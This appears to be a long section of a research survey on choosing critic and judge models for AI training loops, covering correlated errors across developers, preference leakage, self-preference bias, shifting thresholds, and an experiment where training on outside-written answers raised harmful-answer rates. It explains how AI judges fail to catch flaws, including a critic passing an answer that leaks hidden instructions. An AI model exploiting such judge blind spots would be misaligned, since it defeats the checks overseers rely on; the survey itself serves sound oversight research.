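A critic for written principles could use a similar approach. For the houseplant plan, it could calculate the profit per box from the user's message before seeing the generator's answer, then compare the two results. This would keep a confident answer from influencing the calculation, though the medical study didn't test it on text.

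### Different developers, similar mistakes

A critic from another developer may still make the same mistakes as the generator. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 percent. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice.

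Test writers include tempting wrong options, which makes models agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, but some pairs agree too often for this to be the explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same option on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public link between the two models, so a developer could easily have picked one as an independent critic of the other.

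More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and, on Hugging Face, shared architecture. On HELM, the regression predicts 60 percent agreement between two models of average accuracy from different companies. Agreement rises to about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate, whereas sharing a company adds only 2 points. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 7, and a shared architecture 8. Choosing another developer therefore helps, but it may help less when both models are strong.

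Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers subtract the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree, calculated from the probabilities they give to each option. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. For example, two models that are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions would agree about 65 percent of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80 percent of the time, $\kappa$ is 0.42.

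The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. This trend also held within individual subject areas, and question difficulty explained little of it.

Similarity also affected how models judged each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark, without an answer key, written answers from 39 models. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scored against an answer key, Llama-3.1-70B got 51 percent and Qwen2.5-7B got 41 percent. All nine judges favoured similar models, even after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the models being judged. Critics can also favour the writing style of related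 models, which is a separate source of bias.

The target model may also benefit from a critic that differs from it. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models improved more on tasks where the two had been less similar. The link weakened but remained after they adjusted for the difference in accuracy. Neither this result nor the judging results prove that similarity is the cause, because the researchers could not make two models more alike while keeping everything else fixed.

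#### What correlated errors cost when two critics check an answer

A developer can keep an answer only if two critics accept it. The table shows an invented case in which the generator is right 60 percent of the time and each critic accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. A correlation of 0 means the critics' verdicts on equally good answers are independent, and 1 means the critics always agree.

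| Correlation between critics | Right answers both accept | Wrong answers both accept | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 9% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 19.5% | 87% |
| 1 | 90% | 30% | 82% |

If the two critics' errors are independent, the second check reduces false passes as much as a single critic with a 10 percent false-pass rate would. If their errors are perfectly correlated, the second check doubles the computation needed for checking without reducing false passes. Real pairs will usually fall between these extremes, and a developer can measure where by running both critics on the same labelled answers.

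In an October 2026 experiment, two different models found more errors than one model used twice, though the experiment does not show why. Song Tae-Eun (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the experiment's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 had written these pieces. Two reviews by the same model, each in a new conversation, found 42.7 percent of the errors. One such review and one by a different model found 56.7 percent.

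That was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may come from a better reviewer rather than from combining two different ones. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model. Song also excluded one set of reviews because its records might not have been genuine model output, and the remaining same-model records lack the raw text. These problems make the size of the gain uncertain.

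#### Evidence that difference helps without extra strength

Better evidence on whether a critic needs to be stronger comes from Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*. Their critic never writes a verdict. It reads the question and the generator's answer, and a program calculates how improbable the critic finds the answer's words:

$$\text{CMP}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\ln p_v(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\right)$$

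In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y_i$ is the answer's token at position $i$, $y_{<i}$ is the text before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens. The critic gives each token the probability $p_v$. A high score means the critic would have been unlikely to write the answer, which may indicate that the answer is wrong.

The researchers measured how often the critic gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this happened 73 percent of the time on average, compared with 59 percent for a similar score based on the generator's own uncertainty. When Qwen-7B scored answers from OLMo-7B, a model of the same size from another family, the figure was 90 percent, compared with 50 percent for OLMo-7B's own uncertainty.

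On MMLU, the score's success showed no clear link to how much stronger the critic was than the generator. This suggests that a critic can help simply by being a different model, although a moderate link would be easy to miss with about 15 pairs of models. On trivia questions, a stronger critic did help, and in several pairs the generator's own uncertainty was a better guide than the score. The largest models tested had 8 billion parameters.

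The score takes little computation, so a developer could use it to choose which answers need a full review. It doesn't show what is wrong with an answer, and an answer may be improbable only because its style is unusual. For a principle about frank advice, a critic that normally flatters users might even assign a lower probability to the honest answer than to the bad one.

### Principles without an answer key

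Most of these experiments need an answer key. Researchers can count how often a critic passes a wrong Sudoku solution because they know which solutions are wrong, but people may disagree about whether an answer is tactful or flattering. The findings about different critics may still apply to principles about tact or flattery, but the measured rates do not.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tests whether models can tell if a long research report or a record of a coding task meets one written requirement. Some requirements resemble the principles in a constitution. In one example, the assistant must not reveal its hidden instructions. It refuses to paste a secret key but explains that a workspace rule forbids it, which reveals the instruction. The critic noticed the refusal and marked the requirement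 as met.

The test has 2,458 cases with human labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on research reports, with a balanced accuracy of 94.7 percent, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding records, with 89.4 percent. Human annotators scored 94.5 percent on the reports and 90.5 percent on the coding records. Llama-3.1-8B, which many of the older experiments used, scored only 51.6 percent on research reports, close to guessing. Old results from small critics can therefore greatly overstate the errors that current critics make.

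The best critic also depended on the requirement. In research reports, Gemini scored 95.7 on reasoning and GPT-5.4 scored 86.4. In coding records, GPT-5.4 scored 92.6 on planning and Gemini scored 83.7. A developer with a long constitution may need different critics for different principles, and could not tell this from one average score.

Peng and colleagues removed requirements that depend on personal taste or that the available evidence cannot settle. Even on the remaining requirements, two groups of human annotators disagreed in 9.6 percent of cases before resolving their differences. Annotators would probably disagree more often about a principle such as "do not flatter the user at the cost of accuracy".

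Disagreement also makes a critic's false-pass rate harder to measure. Suppose people label 100 answers as violating a principle, but 10 of them comply. A critic that accepts 10 percent of real violations and 90 percent of compliant answers would pass 9 of the 90 violations and 9 of the 10 mislabelled answers. Its measured false-pass rate would be 18 percent, almost twice the real one. A developer can reduce this error by having several people review the answers that were labelled as violations but accepted by the critic. If the reviewers still disagree, the principle probably needs clearer wording before any critic can apply it consistently.

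## Preference leakage: critics that favour related models

A critic tends to miss more mistakes by models in its own family than by other models, even on tasks with right answers. When the principles concern tone or values, the critic may also reward its family's habits of style, and the target model may then learn them. If the developer tests the target model with another model from that family, the test rewards the same habits again.

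Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, studied the testing half of this problem. Preference leakage occurs when a judge gives a student model inflated scores because the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. In a generator-critic loop, the student is the target model. Li and colleagues count three relations:

- The judge and the data generator are the same model.
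- One descends from the other, either by further training or by learning from its output.
- Both belong to one model family, such as different sizes or versions of GPT.

### How the leakage score works

The researchers gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3-70B, then trained a separate student model to imitate each one's answers. The students started as pretrained versions of Mistral-7B or Qwen-2.5-14B, because the chat versions might already have learned from other models' output. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the students' answers on two sets of questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

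Let $W(i,j)$ be the share of comparisons that the student of model $i$ wins when model $j$ judges, and let $A(i,j)$ be the average of $W(i,i)$ and $W(i,j)$. The leakage score for two models is:

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W(i,i)-A(i,j)}{A(i,j)}+\frac{W(j,j)-A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right)$$

On AlpacaEval, the Mistral student trained on GPT-4o's data beat the one trained on Gemini's in 55.1 percent of comparisons when GPT-4o judged, but in only 36.8 percent when Gemini judged. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9 percent above the average of the two, 45.95 percent. Gemini's student won 63.2 percent of comparisons when Gemini judged and 44.9 percent when GPT-4o judged, so Gemini's figure is 16.9 percent above the average for that student. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9 and 16.9 percent, or 18.4 percent. A developer who used only one of these judges would have concluded that the judge's own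 data were better.

A positive score does not show which judge is biased, since one biased judge is enough to produce it. The researchers therefore had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Compared with their choices, Gemini favoured its own student the most and Llama favoured its own the least. The scores fit this pattern. Averaged over the two tests, they were between 16 and 28 percent for pairs that included Gemini, but between −0.1 and 1.7 percent for the pair of GPT-4o and Llama. Leakage is therefore common but does not affect every pair of models.

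### The effect of each relation

The next table gives the average scores for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. In the inheritance rows, a student of the judge generated the training data for a new student.

| Relation between data generator and judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts in both rounds of training | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
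| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges) | 2.8% |

Critics favoured related models almost as much when one model had been trained on the other's output as when the two were the same model, and far more than when they only shared a brand. A developer who picks an open model as critic should therefore find out whose output it was trained on, as well as who released it. The last row may look reassuring partly because its judges were older and weaker, which could have made their choices noisier.

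The training method also made a large difference. The score fell from 23.6 to 5.2 percent when GPT-4o and Gemini only chose between two answers and the students learned from those choices through DPO. This is the closest test of what a student picks up from a critic's choices alone. In the full loop, the target model also learns from text that the generator wrote and the critic helped reshape, so the leak could be larger, but Li and colleagues did not test that combination.

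Mixing in human-written data or answers from many other models lowered the leakage score roughly in proportion to the amount added. The researchers found no threshold for the share of related data below which leakage disappeared.

### Why leakage is hard to detect

Developers often cannot trace how models are related, because most companies do not disclose their training data. When the judges were asked whether an answer came from their own student, they did about as well as guessing, with accuracy between 41 and 53 percent. But the students had clearly picked up recognisable traits, because a small classifier that the researchers trained on their answers identified the right student out of three 82.4 percent of the time.

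Much of the leakage seems to come from style and formatting. Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers while keeping their content. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, removing the original style lowered the leakage score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent, and removing the formatting lowered it to 9.8 percent. The rest may come from content, or from style that remained after the rewriting.

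Leakage was weakest on mathematics and stronger on open-ended questions such as writing, so it probably affects judgements of tone more than judgements of numbers.

Explicitly warning the judge about the bias did not help. On human-labelled comparisons, the researchers measured how far a judge's errors in favour of related models exceeded its errors against them. This gap was 17.8 without the warning and 18.3 with it. Written reasoning lowered it only to 15.6. The best method, which estimated the bias on similar held-out examples and corrected for it, lowered it to 7.3.

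### Generator, critic and evaluator as separate choices

A related critic can distort the training data, and a related evaluator can then hide the distortion. The table shows how this works with three unrelated model families, A, B and C.

| Generator | Critic | Final evaluator | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | The critic passes A's habits, and the evaluator rewards them |
| A | A | B | The critic passes A's habits, but the evaluator has a chance to expose them |
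| A | B | A | The data may be better, but the evaluator inflates the result |
| A | B | B | The evaluator rewards whatever the critic wrongly rewarded |
| A | B | C | The three may still share mistakes |

The fourth row is easy to overlook because the developer chose a separate critic but then used it twice, as Gallego did in the safety experiment. Even the setup in the last row needs some human labels to catch the mistakes that all three share.

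### Are the related answers simply better?

A critic might prefer its own family's answers because they are better. A developer would want to keep that preference, so a useful measurement has to separate it from bias.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. They used four open model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, one judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements. No model judged its own answers, so any preference for a judge's own family was a preference for a related model's answers.

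If $P(j,f)$ is the average support that judge $j$ gives to answers from family $f$, the extra support from a family's own judge is:

$$\text{lift}_f=P(f,f)-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{j\neq f}P(j,f)$$

The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7 percent support, and the other three judges gave them 42.1 percent, a lift of 7.6 points. Comparing judges on the same answers in this way showed a lift for all four families: 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for others made Yi look unbiased, because Yi's answers were the weakest, and Qwen look heavily biased, because Qwen's were the strongest.

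Adding human judgements of quality to the statistical model did not shrink the family effect, but this check is limited because the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. The judges assigned about twice as high a probability per token to text from related models as to text from other families, and accounting for this familiarity reduced the family effect by 61 percent. That does not prove that familiarity causes the preference, because good answers may also be more predictable.

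The judges also showed a position bias unrelated to model family. When the researchers swapped the order of two answers, the judges changed their choice 55.4 percent of the time, and Gemma did so 78.8 percent of the time. Random choice would give 50 percent, so some judges were mostly choosing by position. Awuni and colleagues counted every reversal as a tie, which cancels the position effect but can also hide some family preference. A developer whose critic compares an aligned answer with a bad one should run the comparison in both orders.

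Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, controlled for quality by comparing only answers that seemed equally good. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and two models outside that group, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. On difficult cases, human groupings of the answers matched this rule 79.8 percent of the time.

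Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model, in both orders. To measure self-preference, the researchers took the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times and subtracted a baseline. The baseline was the share of pairs in which it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, an open model from Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs against a baseline of 43.4 percent, a self-preference of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3 percent against a baseline of 42.2 percent, a self-preference of −22.9 points.

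Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three showed no clear preference. Of the thirteen models that could reliably tell a much better answer from a worse one, six had a self-preference above 8 points, four were below −8 and three fell in between. A developer therefore has to measure a critic's bias, because neither the critic's skill at judging nor the general idea that models favour their own answers predicts its direction.

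The baseline corrects for models whose choice changes with the order of the answers, but not for preferences about qualities such as length. A model that prefers short answers and also writes them is still counted as showing self-preference. Yang and colleagues also note that they could not separate a model's preference for its own answers from a preference for answers by other models in its family.

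Criteria that a program can check give the clearest way to separate favouritism from real differences in quality. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) looked only at requirements that an answer had failed, so any pass was an error. On coding tests, most of the twelve judges passed their own failed answers more often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 did so 20 times as often, but it made few errors overall, so this ratio compares small numbers.

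Pombal and colleagues also tested medical conversations, where doctors' criteria cover matters such as tone. Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points and was stronger for criteria about communication than about accuracy. It was also stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a virtue. Many principles are prohibitions, so a developer could try asking the critic whether an answer "states the loss plainly" as well as whether it flatters. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

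### Unrelated critics read the same principle differently

Choosing a critic from another family reduces favouritism, but it also changes how the loop applies its principles. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. They first used models to write principles explaining people's choices in existing preference data. Six models then applied 60 of these principles to pairs of answers, choosing the answer each principle favoured or marking the principle as not applicable.

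When two models agreed that a principle applied, they favoured the same answer about 73 percent of the time. A single model repeating the task agreed with itself about 81 percent of the time, and chance would give about 50 percent. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore inconsistency that a single model also shows, but changing the model adds to it.

The weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, accounts for part of the gap. Without it, average agreement on the researchers' improved set of principles rises from 73.0 to 76.5 percent. Filtering out poor principles and rewriting unclear ones to produce that set raised agreement by less than a percentage point, so better wording may not be enough. Many of the principles concerned matters such as detail and formatting, so agreement on values could be higher or lower.

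A list of principles also doesn't specify what to do when they conflict. A model that read the whole list chose the same answer as a simple majority vote of the separate principles only 73.4 percent of the time with the original principles, and 78.4 percent with the improved ones. A developer with a long constitution should therefore write down which principles take priority, or each critic will rank them in its own way.

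Critics also disagree when they apply real constitutions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models checked 5,000 answers against OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. The researchers found that most disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights.

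### Moving a threshold to another critic

A developer cannot fix the problem just by adjusting the threshold. Claude and o3 agreed on 67.5 percent of the answers. Given their flagging rates, Claude alone flagged about 22.5 percent and o3 alone about 10 percent. If the developer relaxed Claude's standard until it flagged as many answers as o3, Claude would still pass the 10 percent that only o3 flagged. For the totals to match, Claude would also have to flag at least 10 percent that o3 passed, so the two would still disagree on at least 20 percent of answers.

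The invented scores below show three ways a new critic can differ from the old one. All the answers respond to the houseplant plan, and the original threshold is 8.

| Answer | Old critic | New critic 1 | New critic 2 | New critic 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the loss bluntly | 9 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| States the loss after a compliment | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Mentions thin margins only | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
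| Praises the plan | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

New critic 1 scores answers one point higher, so a threshold of 9 restores the old decisions. New critic 2 gives a gentler answer a higher score, and no threshold would make it accept the blunt answer and reject the one with the compliment. New critic 3 gives the first three answers nearly the same score, so its scores are of little use.

Some judges are simply stricter than others. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, changing the judge changed how many answers passed a fixed mark of 50. Correcting for each judge's average strictness largely restored the pass rates, and the ranking of the systems stayed stable.

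However, such a correction may not carry over to another principle. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that essay judges differed from human markers by 23 to 189 points on a 1,000-point scale, and that the gap changed with the marking scheme. Upgrading a judge within the same family shifted scores by up to 13 percent of the scale. On a 10-point scale, a shift that large is more than a point, enough to make a threshold of 8 much easier or harder to meet.

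*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) recommends testing a new critic on a fixed set of answers before using it. If the new critic differs from the old one only in strictness, the developer can adjust the threshold. If it ranks the answers differently, it has to score the old answers again, because no conversion can recover the old ranking. If it fails to separate good answers from bad ones, the developer should not use its scores.

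For this loop, the fixed set should include human labels and many answers close to the threshold, where a small shift changes the most decisions. The developer can then choose the new threshold by its false-pass rate on each principle instead of reusing the old one. If a provider updates the critic during a project, the developer needs to run the same check on the pairs from before and after the update before combining them.

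## The 11-model safety experiment: good and bad answers from different models

In *More is Less*, Wang and colleagues trained models on pairs in which the chosen answer always came from another model and the rejected answer came from the model being trained. These models gave harmful answers far more often than models trained only on their own answers. This is a reason not to have a strong, unrelated critic write the aligned answer, even though it could probably write a better one than the generator. The experiment had no critic giving feedback, so it is evidence only about which model should write each answer, not about the rest of the loop.

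### Who wrote the answers

The six target models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, with two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Each one first learned to imitate 50,000 general examples and 50,000 safety examples. The researchers then took 10,000 prompts from SafeRLHF, a public set of safety data, and filled the pairs in several ways:

- Own answers: the target model wrote several answers, and a reward model picked the best as chosen and the worst as rejected.
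- Pools: the reward model picked the best and worst answers from a pool written by the six target models, or by eleven models, which were those six, four larger open models and GPT-4o.
- Direct pairs: an outside answer was always the chosen one, and the target model's own answer was the rejected one. The outside answer came from GPT-4o, from a larger open model, or from SafeRLHF, where people had preferred it to another answer.
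- Human-labelled pairs: both answers and the label came from SafeRLHF.

After DPO, each model answered the first 100 requests in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, such as asking for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the percentage of answers that scored 5.

| Chosen and rejected answers | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
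|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's best, target's worst | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14 |
| Best and worst of 11 models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22 |
| Human-labelled pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 26 |
| Best and worst of 6 models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28 |
| GPT-4o, target | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 54 |
| Larger open model, target | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 55 |
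| SafeRLHF's preferred answer, target | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 57 |

With only 100 requests, a small difference such as Qwen2's 27 and 30 percent may be chance. The direct pairs did at least 29 percentage points worse than the target's own answers for every model, which is unlikely to be chance. Preference leakage cannot explain this gap either, because GPT-4o was the judge and any bias towards its own style should have helped the models trained on its answers. The researchers give no rates for the models before preference training, so it is unclear whether the direct pairs made them less safe or only failed to make them safer.

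The choice of data seemed to have little effect on general ability. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 general prompts, and each target model's average score on five multiple-choice tests varied by no more than 2 points. But these averages can hide larger changes on individual tests that offset each other. Training Mistral v0.3 on GPT-4o's answers instead of its own lowered its MMLU score from 43 to 37 percent and raised its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 39 to 50 percent.

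### Learning authorship instead of safety

Wang and colleagues think the models trained on direct pairs learned to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of what made it safe. If GPT-4o writes every chosen answer and the target model writes every rejected one, the target can reduce the DPO loss by shifting towards GPT-4o's wording.

Two observations fit this account. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's chosen answers from the target's rejected ones with almost no overlap in scores, but the scores overlapped much more when one model had written both answers. The training loss also fell almost to zero within a few steps on the GPT-4o pairs, while on the target's own pairs it fell slowly and stayed fairly high. DPO gives each pair less weight as its loss falls, from 0.5 at the start of training to about 0.01 at a loss of 0.01. If wording alone brings the loss down that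 far, the pairs can then teach the target almost nothing about safety.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a habit of style reveals about the label when one model always writes the chosen answer and another always writes the rejected one. Suppose that a fraction $p_c$ of the first model's answers have some feature, such as a bulleted list, and a fraction $p_r$ of the second model's do. A classifier that sees only this feature can pick the chosen answer with accuracy

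$$\text{Acc}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

For example, if the first model uses lists in 80 percent of its answers and the second in 30 percent, only the chosen answer has a list in 56 percent of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 6 percent. In the other 38 percent, both or neither do, so the classifier has to guess and gets half of them right. Its accuracy is 56 plus 19, or 75 percent, even though it doesn't assess quality.

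More data from the same two models does not help, because their habits still differ in the same way. An overall average can also hide the problem. If the first model uses lists in 80 percent of mathematics answers and 20 percent of essays, and the second model does the reverse, lists look useless as a clue when the two subjects are mixed equally. But within each subject, whether an answer uses lists identifies the chosen answer 80 percent of the time, and the target model can distinguish the subjects.

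When the answers come from a pool of models, a model that often uses lists sometimes writes the chosen answer and sometimes the rejected one, so a list is a weaker clue to which answer was chosen. The clue disappears only if the better answers are no more likely to have lists than the worse ones. When one model writes both answers under the same prompt, $p_c$ and $p_r$ start out equal, and only the judge's preferences can make them differ.

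Curci and colleagues tested this on general tasks, including mathematics, code and following instructions. For OLMo2-1B, a small open model, DPO on data from many models with labels from a judge raised the average score by 4.8 points. DPO on data from a fixed pair of models, with the larger model's answer always chosen, lowered it by 0.1 points on average across the pairs tested. The first data set had the advantage of a judge, but adding more models without a judge also recovered part of the loss for most target models. These results make the shortcut more plausible, although none of the tests concerned safety.

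### How far the results show the cause

One comparison in the safety experiment nearly isolates the effect of who wrote the rejected answer. The human-labelled pairs and the pairs in the table's last row have the same prompts and chosen answers, but the last row replaces SafeRLHF's rejected answers with the target model's own. This change raised the attack success rate by 27 to 37 points in every model, so the quality of the chosen answers cannot fully explain the differences in that rate.

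However, the replacement also changed how accurate the labels were. People had judged SafeRLHF's rejected answers to be worse than the chosen answers, but nobody had compared the target's answers with those chosen answers. All the target models had already learned from safety examples, so they may have refused some of the harmful prompts. If a refusal became the rejected answer, it could train the target to refuse less, as with RLCD's labels. Even if GPT-4o also refused, the pair trained the target away from its own way of refusing.

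Bad labels might therefore explain much of the gap between the direct pairs and the rest. When a reward model chose both answers, using a pool of models instead of one to write them raised the average attack success rate from 14 percent to 22 or 28 percent. The direct pairs, which had no such check, reached 54 to 57 percent. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which a reward model also chooses between the outside answer and the target's own, but they give no separate rates for it. Comparing those rates with the direct pairs' would show how much of the damage comes from the labels.

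The number of authors does not seem to be the problem in itself. For four of the six models, the pool of eleven gave a lower rate than the pool of six.

The classifier's success is also ambiguous, because it doesn't show whether the difference it found was misleading. If every chosen answer refused and every rejected one helped with a crime, a classifier could separate them easily, and a target model that learned the same difference would be safer. Wang and colleagues looked for the misleading feature by removing likely candidates from the direct pairs that used SafeRLHF's preferred answers. Matching the average length of the two answers only lowered the attack success rate from 51 to 49 percent. Removing stray formatting raised it to 60 percent, and keeping only pairs in which both answers were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53 percent. None of these features explains the result on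 its own, though a combination of many small differences still might.

A more direct test would separate authorship from safety. A researcher could pair a harmful answer by GPT-4o with a refusal by the target model, then measure how DPO changed the probability of each. If training on direct pairs made the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, the target would have learned to favor answers based on their author rather than their safety. Wang and colleagues did not run such a test.

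The way safety was measured also leaves some doubt about the results. An older measure counts an attack as successful unless the answer contains a stock refusal phrase. By that measure, the pool of eleven models did best, with an average rate of 36 percent, compared with 54 percent for the target's own answers. GPT-4o's scores are probably the better guide, because a model can refuse in other words. For example, one model trained on its own answers called a request "not appropriate for this platform". But neither measure tests how often the models refuse harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on both.

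### A different critic does not require a different author

A reason to use a critic from another model family is to catch mistakes the generator misses. The risk in the safety experiment comes from having different models write the good and bad answers, so a developer can use such a critic and still have one model write every answer. The table shows how the outside model's role affects which model writes each answer.

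| What the outside model does | Writer of the chosen answer | Writer of the rejected answer | Does style reveal the label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores answers | Generator | Generator | Only as far as the critic favours a style |
| Gives feedback | Generator | Generator | Somewhat, if revision changes the style |
| Rewrites the chosen answer | Outside model | Generator | Probably a lot |
| Rewrites both answers | Outside model | Outside model | Probably little |

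*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of open models from Japan, gives an example of the first row. Each target model writes several answers to a prompt, and a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, scores them. Safety answers are scored from 1 to 5, and the developers keep the target model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers if the higher score is above 3 and the two scores differ by at least 1.

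Constitutional DPO, from Chen and colleagues, belongs in the third row. Its target models improved greatly, so rewriting by an outside model does not always fail. The target models' larger size, the judge's filtering and the extra loss term may have helped. A stronger model that makes only small edits would keep most of the generator's wording, so the style of the edited answers should reveal less. Zhang's cleaning step is closest to the last row, since GPT-4o-mini removed the same kinds of defects from both answers.

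Using the same model to write both answers reduces the problem but does not remove it, because a model can write differently under different instructions. Suppose the generator writes the bad answer once but revises the aligned answer three times after criticism. If 70 percent of the revised answers open with a direct verdict and only 20 percent of the bad ones do, the formula from Curci and colleagues gives an accuracy of 75 percent for that feature alone. The target model might then learn to open with a verdict on the houseplant plan, even one that praises the plan.

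The developer can limit this by editing the bad answer in a similar way. Using the critic's feedback, the generator would match the aligned answer's length, tone and layout while keeping the flattery. The developer can then test whether style still predicts the label, using a classifier that receives only features such as length and layout. The classifier should not receive the full text, because it could then succeed by recognising the flattery, which is what the pair is meant to teach.

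### Refusals in the model's own words

The same question arises when developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of chosen answer for a 1.9-billion-parameter model built at the Chinese video company Bilibili. One was a human-written refusal from a collection, and the other was a refusal the target model wrote when instructed to refuse. In both cases, the rejected answer was the model's ordinary response to the request.

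The team adopted the self-written refusals. It reports that the human-written ones made the model refuse too often and forget some of what it had learned, while the self-written ones did not. The team attributes this to perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The target model assigned the human refusals low probability, so DPO had to change it more to make them likely. The report gives no figures for this comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown.

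The published example suggests a second explanation. When a user asks how to make a computer virus, the human-written refusal only apologises and invites another question, while the model's own refusal explains why viruses cause harm and suggests ways to protect a computer. The human-written refusal could follow almost any prompt, so making it more likely could easily lead to refusals of harmless requests, whereas the model's refusal makes sense only after a question about viruses. A specific refusal written by a person might have worked just as well, but Li and colleagues do not describe testing this.

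In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the probability that a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model gave to each token of different answers. In pairs from a public data set with many authors, the typical probability was about 32 percent for chosen answers and about 15 percent for rejected ones. In pairs the model had written itself, it was about 76 percent for both. Token probability therefore helped to predict which answer was chosen in the public pairs, but was almost useless for this in the model's own pairs.

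Training on its own answers also gave that model a higher length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, 23.7 percent compared with 20.8, with the same reward model choosing the pairs. However, its average response grew from about 1,620 to 2,200 characters, so the model learned to write longer answers even though both answers in each pair came from the same model.

A model's own answers are not always the best training data. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models on either their own answers or answers from a public data set, and used the same reward model to label both. The table shows how many percentage points the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 changed after one round.

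| Target model | Own answers | Outside answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr-7B, before preference training | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion parameters | −1.6 | +0.2 |

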